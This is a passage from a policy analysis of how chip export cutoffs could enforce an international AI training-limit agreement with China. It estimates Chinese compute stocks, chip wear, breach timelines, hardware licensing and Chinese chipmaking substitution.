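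CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is poorly suited to deciding whether to cut off chips. It works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block a cutoff, and Taiwan is not a member. An AI agreement would need a smaller group. Including Taiwan would be difficult because Beijing would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state, but Taiwan could act in parallel under its own law, as it did in June 2025 when it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its export control list.

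A cutoff would also cost some members much more than others. China accounted for over a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix both own large memory plants in China that Beijing could disrupt. Members would be more willing to vote for a cutoff if they agreed beforehand to share losses and hold joint stocks of rare earths. Washington would gain most from stopping a Chinese violation, so it would probably have to pay the largest share.

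The United States could still stop much of the supply alone by using the foreign direct product rule. A joint vote would therefore reassure China only if the United States promised not to use that rule against China without its partners' consent as long as China complied. A treaty or an act of Congress would make the promise stronger than a president's word, though the United States can leave a treaty and a later Congress can repeal a law.

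## How long a cutoff takes to hurt a country that already has chips

Even if every supplier joined a cutoff on the same day, the target's data centres would keep running. A government planning to break an AI agreement would therefore ask how much it could do with the chips it already had before the lack of new ones held it back.

### Stock and flow

A country's installed stock is the AI chips it already has in working order, and the flow is what it adds or loses each year. Under a complete cutoff, the stock changes as follows:

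$$N_{t+1} = N_t - W_t + P_t + G_t$$

Here $N_t$ is the stock at the start of year $t$, in H100-equivalents. During the year, $W_t$ chips wear out or go out of use, domestic plants produce $P_t$, and smugglers bring in $G_t$ (leakage).

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of that is inside China, with about 460,000 from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and 900,000 from Chinese chipmakers. Chinese users rented the rest, just over 1 million, abroad. Epoch AI's lower figure of about 1 million for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese chip brands.

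If 10% of those 1.8 million wore out in a year, China would lose 180,000. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. At that rate the stock would grow to 2.1 million in a year even if Chinese plants made nothing. Even the low end of the estimate, 189,000, would cover the losses. Tougher enforcement after a violation might push smuggling below that, but the stock would shrink only if more chips wore out than smugglers and Chinese plants together supplied.

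### How long the chips last

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the exact lifetimes of AI chips as controversial, but says many sold in 2023 or earlier are likely still in use.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the most pessimistic assumption, that 30% of computing capacity disappears each year. The figure comes from Titan, an older American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs) lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, so Titan's original processors may have been unusually fragile.

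Records from Meta suggest lower rates for newer chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. GPU problems caused 58.7% of them, or roughly one problem a year for every ten chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Just under a third came from the GPUs' own memory, processors or heat sensors. With eight GPUs per server, that is about three problems a year for every hundred chips. HBM was the most common cause.

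When a fault interrupts a computing job, the chip usually survives. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, distinguish transient faults, such as a passing memory error, from permanent ones that need a repair or a new part. They also found that one of two Meta clusters built to the same design failed almost three times as often as the other and needed its GPUs swapped about three times as often. They think heavier use may explain the difference. A country that couldn't replace its chips might therefore make them last longer by running them less hard, though it would get less computing from them.

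The table shows how much of a chip stock would remain if lost chips were not replaced. The first two rows treat Meta's problem rates as permanent losses, and the third is based on Titan.

| Lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 24% |

A cutoff would also end the manufacturer's support, but China already manages without it for restricted chips, which Nvidia can't legally repair or replace there. By July 2025 about a dozen small companies were repairing them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One could fix up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, charging $1,400 to $2,800 each, and another could fix up to 200. If twelve companies averaged the same rate as these two, they could fix about 50,000 chips a year,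 or 5% of a stock of a million. People in the trade said a GPU generally ran for two to five years before it needed repair.

Nvidia told reporters that using restricted chips without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." The growth of the repair trade suggests that many Chinese owners disagree. It's less clear whether repairers could keep a very large cluster running, because a few bad chips can hold up thousands of good ones. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied an American research system in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. Still, unless Chinese chips fail as fast as Titan's did, wear alone would take years to do serious damage.

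### Falling behind with the same number of chips

A cutoff hurts a country sooner if everyone else keeps buying chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will soon grow at about the same rate, because recent sales will make up most of it.

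Suppose a country with 10% of the world's compute loses all new supply, including its own production, while the world total still grows 2.5-fold each year. Its share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. But except for chips that wear out, it can do as much computing as before, and it can train better models as training methods improve.

The country's falling share of the world's computing power would hurt companies that compete for customers by running larger models for more people. It would also worry a government that expects military strength to depend on relative computing power. But it wouldn't stop a forbidden training run, because the number of operations the country can complete doesn't depend on what its rivals own.

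If the agreement has frozen everyone's stock, a cutoff doesn't cause even a relative loss. The country would still have 10% after one year and after two, and would lose only replacements for worn-out chips. The other parties could punish it by expanding their own stocks, but that would mean abandoning the limits they were trying to enforce. A ceiling on training runs avoids this problem if countries can keep adding chips to run finished models, because a cutoff would then stop growth that the agreement allows.

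### A forbidden run at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much a country could do with chips it already has. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s. They found only two other sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed it.

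Suppose an agreement caps training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Huawei uses the whole site to reach that size. If each H100-equivalent performs $10^{15}$ operations a second at 40% utilisation, the run takes

$$T = \frac{10^{26}}{81{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 36 days. This assumes that the engineers have already done their smaller experiments, that no other customer needs the site, and that the chips work together as well as Nvidia's do. It also leaves out time lost to breakdowns. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range.

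| Assumption | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 36 days |
| Low end of the 90% range for the site (36,000 H100-equivalents) | 80 days |
| High end of that range (141,000) | 21 days |
| 20% utilisation | 71 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic throughout | 18 days |
| Training stops for breakdowns 56% of the time | 81 days |

The 8-bit row uses the site total in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is about twice the speed assumed in the central estimate. The last row draws on Meta's experience. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs training in step would have a failure every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 44% of the time for training. They raised that to 80% by restarting only the affected group of chips, and a similar method at Horinger would shorten the run to 45 days.

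A cutoff of finished chips would come too late in every row. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei's chips take four months to go from sale to operation. If imported chips take as long, those delivered just before a cutoff would still be entering service four months later. By then, Horinger could have completed the run three times at the central estimate. The site also uses no American chips, so stopping Nvidia's deliveries would not affect it. The snapback procedure in the Iran agreement could take up to 65 days, so the run could have finished before any penalty began.

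A higher ceiling would leave more time. Horinger alone would need almost ten years to reach $10^{28}$ FLOP. All 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would need about 160 days, if companies could somehow combine them. A cutoff of finished chips on the first day would affect only the last few weeks of that run, so the other parties would still need to stop the run some other way.

### How the delay depends on what suppliers cut

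Controls on finished chips probably begin to affect a country's AI models in one to two years. Companies take about 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. The shortage would affect services that run finished models sooner. A cutoff of chipmaking equipment takes longer to have an effect, because existing machines keep making chips and the shortage appears only when plants need to expand or move to a better process. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and by about 2023 the loss was clearly limiting its chipmakers.

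The table gives rough figures for these delays. The HBM figure is for a buyer that has stored a year's supply.

| What suppliers cut | First effect on computing power | Effect on new models |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | As soon as access ends | Within months |
| Finished chips | About 4 months | 1 to 2 years |
| HBM | About 1 year | 2 to 3 years |
| Chipmaking equipment | About 4 years | 5 to 6 years |

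A supplier can only cut off what it is already providing. The United States already restricts China's access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced equipment and rented computing, so an agreement would have to restore some of this supply before cutting it off could serve as a new penalty. The threat to cut off HBM would also weaken as Chinese production grew. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

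Slow penalties are especially weak when the target expects them to be short. Suppose each kind of cutoff would do a country 40 units of harm a year once it took effect, and the country expects its leaders to negotiate an end to it after two years. Losing rented computing, which hurts immediately, would do 80 units of harm. Losing finished chips, with a delay of one year, would do 40, and losing equipment, with a delay of at least two years, would do none. If the violation is worth 50 units to the country, only the threat to cut off rented computing deters it. The American ban on ZTE lasted 89 days. A ban on finished chips of that length would end before the four-month delay had passed, so it would do little more than make some deliveries late.

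People who expect AI systems to take over most AI research within a few years therefore have reason to give less weight to the threat of cutting off chipmaking equipment, since AI might change the balance of power before the cutoff has an effect. The threat is more useful for an agreement meant to last decades, because a country denied the best machines may make worse chips for many years. But a government deciding whether to start a forbidden training run this spring would probably care much more about losing a data centre this summer than about losing access to equipment.

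### Stockpiling before a breach

A government that plans to break an agreement can stockpile chips and parts before anyone else knows about the breach. Huawei had similar warning when news of the American plan to restrict HBM leaked almost six months before the rule took effect in December 2024. It used the time to store a year's supply, according to the Institute for Progress.

Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that become processors, from TSMC. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2025 that Huawei's stockpiles might be enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. Stockpiled parts could therefore account for most of those sales, which continued long after the United States had restricted the supply.

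Under an AI agreement, a country might receive 1 million H100-equivalents a year and install only 700,000. After three years it would have 900,000 in storage, enough to keep installing chips at the same rate for about 15 months after a cutoff. But the 300,000 chips it stored each year would cost $9 billion at $30,000 each, and would lose value as better chips appeared. A stockpile of parts would be cheaper and easier to hide.

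Inspectors could look for stockpiling by comparing deliveries with chips in use. A growing gap would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't prove that the country planned to break the agreement. Chips can sit unused for months because a building has no power, as the H200s in Hong Kong reportedly have, and a country that meant to comply would still want a reserve if it feared an undeserved cutoff.

### Making the penalty faster

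A cap on each country's total stock of chips would lengthen the time a country needed for a forbidden run. In the earlier example of a ban on runs above $10^{28}$ FLOP, a country had to stay below about 2.4 million H100-equivalents to give the others 120 days to respond. ChinaTalk's estimate for China, including rented computing, is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so without inspections nobody could tell whether China was already over the cap. The cap would also have to cover Chinese-made chips, and the parties would have to lower it as training methods improved. A country that had reached its cap would also have few future deliveries to lose.

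Smaller, more frequent deliveries would leave a violator with fewer unused chips. If deliveries came once a year, a country could break the limits just after one arrived and have 12 months' supply. Monthly deliveries would cut that to one month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. After a sale that large, threatening to stop the next shipment would put little pressure on China for some time.

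Monthly deliveries still add up to a large stock after a few years. They also make the chips less attractive to buyers. Companies commit money to buildings and power long before a data centre opens, and they would hesitate if the chips might stop arriving during construction.

A cutoff would hurt almost immediately if suppliers rented out computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that cutting off everything Chinese users rent abroad would remove over a third of their computing power, whereas cutting off finished chips would at first remove none.

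The country could respond by moving work between its remaining chips. If its companies lost a million rented H100-equivalents, the government could order them to slow down their chatbots and use the freed chips at home for the forbidden training run. The penalty would still hurt, because customers would notice at once, but it wouldn't physically stop the training. A government willing to put up with worse services for two months could still finish the run. Beijing also has good reason to keep its most sensitive work off rented machines, so the forbidden training would probably not be running in the data centres that suppliers could switch off.

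Suppliers could get a similar power over chips they had already sold by making the chips depend on licences that expire. Each chip would contain a protected circuit that let it run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, signed with a secret digital key. After a violation, the holder of the key would stop issuing licences, and the chips would slow down or stop when their existing licences ran out. No one would have to seize the chips. They wouldn't need an internet connection either, because the owner could load each licence by hand.

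Shorter licences would leave a site less time to compute after a cutoff. If a site as powerful as Horinger used such chips and began its run just after a 30-day renewal, it could complete 84% of the $10^{26}$ FLOP before the licences expired. With seven-day licences, it could complete about 20%. Suppliers could instead license a fixed number of operations, which would stop the owner from saving up unused time, but they would still have to limit how many licences a site could hold at once.

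Expiring licences would not affect Huawei's chips or the Nvidia chips already in China. The faster a country's stock of chips grew, the sooner most of its computing power would be under licence. If the stock grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips added in the past two years would make up 84% of it, so most of the country's computing power could be under licence two years after the new chips went on sale. If the stock grew slowly, or an agreement froze it, the old unlicensed chips would remain important for much longer. A determined state could also try to remove the protected circuit or steal the key.

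One American export authorisation required chips to be able to verify their location, according to the Institute for Progress, which recommends easier export terms for chips that can do so. This is a small precedent for making exports depend on a feature of the chip, but knowing where a chip is gives a supplier much less power than being able to stop it. Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and an expiring licence would openly give a foreign supplier the kind of control that Beijing feared. A mistaken or politically motivated refusal to renew the licence could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI developers.

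One way to reduce that fear would be to divide the key among the United States, China and a neutral body, with any two able to renew a licence. Washington then couldn't stop the chips by itself, but after a breach Beijing would need one of the other two to agree to keep them running. Both governments would have to trust the neutral body to resist pressure, and Beijing would need proof that the American designer hadn't built in another way to turn the chips off.

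## How substitutes wear down the leverage

Every Chinese chip that can replace an American one makes China better off without an agreement, which raises its outside option in the bargaining model. Access to foreign chips was worth 100 to China and the limits took away 60, so accepting left it with 40. Suppose better domestic chips raise its outside option from 30 to 50 over five years, or by 4 a year.

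| Year | Outside option | Gain from accepting limits that cost 60 | Costliest limits it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +10 | 70 |
| 1 | 34 | +6 | 66 |
| 2 | 38 | +2 | 62 |
| 3 | 42 | −2 | 58 |
| 4 | 46 | −6 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | −10 | 50 |

The target stops wanting this deal between the second and third years, when its outside option is still worth less than half as much as foreign chips. The supplier in the example needed limits costing at least 37.5, so at this pace a deal with weaker limits would remain possible for about eight years.

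### Four measures of substitution

China leads on one common measure of substitution and trails badly on the others.

| Measure | China's position |
|---|---|
| Share of the home market | Chinese suppliers have about 79% of the AI server market (2026 forecast) |
| Performance per chip | Huawei's best chip is about one seventh as fast as Nvidia's |
| Total output | Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia |
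| Independence in memory and machines | About 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese HBM, and 18% of lithography purchases are domestic |

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share at 50% in May 2025. But a government can raise its own companies' share by keeping foreign chips out. Chinese suppliers could reach the 79% that TrendForce forecasts for 2026 without selling more, if foreign sales fell by about half.

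Huawei's sales are growing. It said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of its Ascend 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the usual 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing a component shortage.

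The 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at the 4-bit arithmetic often used to run models, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. At assumed prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, the B300 does only 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so Chinese chips are a better substitute for running models than for training them.

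Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. According to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026), the company's next systems will join up to 4,096 chips, and clusters of those systems could contain 512,000. But in the largest systems, distant chips share connections that can become congested. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

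Huawei's chips are weak partly because its manufacturer, SMIC, has to use less advanced processes. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone chip made on N+3, which found denser transistors than before but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals achieve. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, was reportedly below 50% on its 7-nanometre process in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC.

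SMIC also has too little capacity. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese chip companies compete for its most advanced production lines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 total is about a quarter of the number of chips Nvidia will sell, but Huawei's chips are so much slower that they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against Nvidia's 23 million.

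Many of those chips also depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 240,000 with Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can make. The foreign stockpile will probably run out this year. The main Chinese supplier of replacement HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

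Chinese chip plants bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The share was over 40% for machines that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it, but only 18% for lithography, and most of those machines were for older chips or packaging.

The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the type SMIC uses for its best chips. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. Many critical parts still come from Japan. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) cites a source who said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Two days later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES,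 2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines.

The news surprised some forecasters. In June, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China would produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That prediction could still prove right, because five machines a year is not commercial scale, but the first machines came sooner than American negotiators might have expected from it.

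China is much further from making its own EUV machines. A prototype in Shenzhen produces EUV light but had not printed a chip as of August. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), the 15-watt EUV light source that a Shanghai start-up showed in October is three to five years from mass production. ASML's light sources deliver about 600 watts. Beijing wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

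### Forecasts to 2031

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that HBM will limit how many chips Huawei can make through 2028. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's production, allows five months for wafers to become finished chips, and subtracts losses from defects. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller company, will add a tenth as much HBM as CXMT makes. Epoch AI similarly estimates Nvidia's production from Nvidia's share of the world's HBM.

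The gap in computing power is then the gap in usable HBM multiplied by the gap in how much computing each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 \approx 100$$

Chinese memory production catches up quickly, but Nvidia's faster chips offset much of the gain. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under a million in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Those totals exclude smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, so Huawei's actual output should be higher.

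The forecast for 2030 is much rougher. If Chinese memory makers processed 2 million wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI calls this scenario optimistic, but even that output would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei hopes to do better by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, and by 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Large chips are hard to stack because both layers have to work. If 70% of small phone chips had no defects, the same defect rate would leave 12% of the largest AI chips usable, and about 1% of stacked pairs. Nvidia will probably stack much denser circuits in 2028.

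The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 with a simpler method, multiplying the number of chips it assumed each company would make by the speeds in the companies' published plans. Even in its high scenario, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. That scenario had Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimates at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. The Council's central estimate was therefore probably much too low, but Nvidia's lead is so large that the error hardly affects the conclusion.

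Chinese accounts are more confident. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes the analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap with the best foreign technology is "no longer wide" and that China will replace foreign chips whether Washington tightens or eases its controls. SMIC's record revenue is weak evidence for his view, because the company attributed its better-than-expected sales to products such as controllers and specialty memory, which are much easier to make than AI processors. People closer to production are more cautious. In March, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the country's chipmaking equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

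American forecasts mostly compare Huawei with Nvidia. That is the right comparison if China wants foreign chips to keep up with the United States, but it is less useful for judging whether China could break a fixed limit. A country with 12 million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of $10^{28}$ FLOP in about 24 days, compared with about 290 days for a country with 1 million. China could therefore remain far behind Nvidia and still have enough chips of its own to break the agreement quickly.

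### Whether using the leverage speeds its loss

A cutoff gives the target a reason to find substitutes and protects its manufacturers from foreign competition. US controls have left the Chinese chipmaker SMIC with captive customers for AI chips, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity, raised prices and nearly tripled its profit. But US controls on chipmaking equipment keep it from making better chips.

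Huawei is the best-known case. The United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019 and cut it off from TSMC the next year. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, but it kept raising its research budget, from 132 billion yuan in 2019 to 180 billion in 2024. It also invested in dozens of Chinese chip and equipment companies. In August 2023, three years after losing TSMC, it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. By 2024 its revenue was close to its 2020 peak.

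The controls changed Huawei's behavior. While it had little reason before 2020 to help SMIC compete with TSMC, engineers from a start-up linked to Huawei now work on Aishengna's lithography machines. But Huawei had announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the restrictions, and its recovery in AI chips relied heavily on evading the restrictions. After six years of trying, it still had not replaced its foreign suppliers, and a teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

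Substitution can take a long time even when a government pays for it, as Japan found with rare earths. In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied imposing an embargo. Japan released the captain within weeks and then set aside about 100 billion yen for recycling, stockpiles, new mines and ways to use less of the metals. In 2011 a state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company.

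China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. But prices collapsed after 2011, and Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders gave it more time to repay. Japan remained almost entirely dependent on China for the heavier rare earths used in heat-resistant magnets, and China still had enough control to make the same threat against the United States in 2025. China lost some of its power over Japan by using its leverage, but the loss took many years, and low prices slowed it. American suppliers would find it harder to undercut Chinese chipmakers, because Beijing can keep American chips out.

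Broader studies also find that lost access encourages innovation, though often with economic losses. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that China's rare-earth restrictions increased innovation and exports outside China in the industries that used the metals most. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, used patents to measure how far U.S. and Chinese technologies had separated, and found that greater separation went with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and company values. Patents are a poor measure of substitution, since a company can patent a new machine long before it can make one that works reliably.

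Export controls can also drive away companies they don't cover. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls also tended to drop Chinese customers the controls didn't cover. Those customers then had reason to look for Chinese suppliers.

One objection is that China would be replacing American chips even without the controls. Beijing was funding its chip industry years before the main controls, and its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness. The controls are responsible only for speeding this effort up, and nobody has measured well by how much. They have also already led Beijing to plan for another cutoff, whether or not one comes. Offering chips under an agreement would therefore be unlikely to end China's efforts to replace them, and a later cutoff might not speed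 those efforts up much.

Foreign chips may also become more valuable to China for some years, even as its own chips improve. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's need for computing is growing faster than its chip production, so its shortage will get worse. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe industry-wide shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

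Suppose the value of access in the model rises from 100 to 130 and the value of the outside option rises from 30 to 50. The target would then accept limits that cause a loss of up to 80, more than the original 70. But if the loss from the limits rises in proportion to the value of access, from 60 to 78, the target gains only 2 by accepting, compared with 10 before. Growing demand can therefore preserve the deal for a while without making it easier to reach.

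### Why a rising power might wait or break its word

A country that expects to need foreign chips less in five years has reason to delay signing an agreement, and reason to break it later if it signs now. James Fearon described this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two countries may both prefer a peaceful settlement to war, but the one growing stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later. The declining country may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown, because the rising country can't offer enough today to make up for what the other expects to lose.

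With chips, the equivalent of attacking early is cutting off supply while that still hurts the target. The table compares the target's choices by adding up what it would get each year over ten years. It assumes that the target's outside option rises as before and then stays at 50, and that the only penalty for breaking the agreement is losing future access to chips.

| Target's choice | Ten-year total |
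|---|---|
| Sign now and comply with limits costing 60 | 400 |
| Never sign | 440 |
| Sign now and break the agreement after three years | 458 |
| Wait five years, then accept limits costing 40 | 490 |
| Sign now, with limits that ease from 60 to 40 after five years | 500 |

A ten-year agreement with fixed limits is the worst choice for the target, even though it would gain from the agreement in the first three years. If it signed anyway, the supplier would have to expect a breach. The target would also keep the chips it had already received, so breaking the agreement is probably worth more to it than the table shows.

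An agreement with limits that ease over time does better than waiting. In the fourth and fifth years the target would give up a total of 8 by complying, but it would then gain 10 a year from the easier limits. The supplier would still gain, because limits costing 40 are above its minimum of 37.5. But this schedule relaxes the limits just as AI is likely to be getting more dangerous. The supplier could keep them strict by offering better chips instead, though that would give the target more computing power to use if it later broke the agreement.

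In these numbers, a gain in ten years counts as much as a gain today. A government that expected AI to transform military power within three years would have much less reason to wait for its chip industry to catch up. Washington might also expect to grow stronger, particularly if American companies were close to building AI systems that could improve themselves. Beijing would then have the same fear, that Washington would sign now and abandon the limits once it had a decisive lead. If each government expects to grow stronger, neither has much reason to sign.

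### Bargaining early, holding out or moving upstream

If the forecasts are roughly right, 2027 and early 2028 look like the best time for Washington to bargain with finished chips and HBM. Huawei will have used up most of its foreign memory, CXMT will still be increasing production, and manufacturing capacity will be short. But verification would still have to rely on inspectors, and Washington would have to offer chips before it knew how well the inspections worked.

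Holding out could make sense if verification improved faster than Chinese chips did, because the supplier in the earlier example had to be more than 62.5% confident that the limits would hold, however badly the target needed chips. But both governments may hold out simply to get better terms. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains that when governments expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to comply with it but also more reason to delay signing until the terms improve. A delay to 2028 would leave Washington bargaining after Chinese memory makers had closed much of the gap in HBM.

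Washington could instead draw leverage from the machines and services that Chinese chip plants need. SMIC makes its advanced chips on lithography machines from ASML, and China won't have enough of its own for years. The MATCH Act, a bill still in committee in Congress as of this summer, would ban selling immersion DUV machines to China and servicing those already there. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. The Dutch may find this easier to accept now because China's share of ASML's sales fell from 33% in 2025 to about 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

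Servicing would suit an AI agreement better than sales of new machines, because plants need it continually and a supplier can stop it after a violation. Chinese plants are already preparing for a cutoff with independent engineers and unofficial spare parts, so it is unclear how quickly production would fall. Suppliers could also offer or withhold the machines that bond layers of chips together, which Huawei needs for LogicFolding. Epoch AI notes that export controls don't cover most of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

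Moving controls upstream to chipmaking machines would also give China more reason to develop its own, as the growth of its toolmakers since 2022 suggests. A permanent ban on servicing the machines would use up this leverage before any negotiation began. If Congress wants servicing to help secure an AI agreement, the MATCH Act would need to let a president restore it in return for verified limits and withdraw it after a violation.

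## Enforcing limits once a rival can do without controlled chips

Cutting off a country's chip supply punishes it only while it needs the withheld chips. If China made enough good chips of its own, or learned to train dangerous models with far fewer, an agreement backed only by the threat of a cutoff would have no penalty for breaking its limits. Better algorithms could have this effect well before Chinese chipmakers catch up with Nvidia.

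### Violations that need fewer chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A single advance can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven. The paper's draft treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a run of that size. After three years of progress at the usual rate, they could train an equally capable model in a little over two months.

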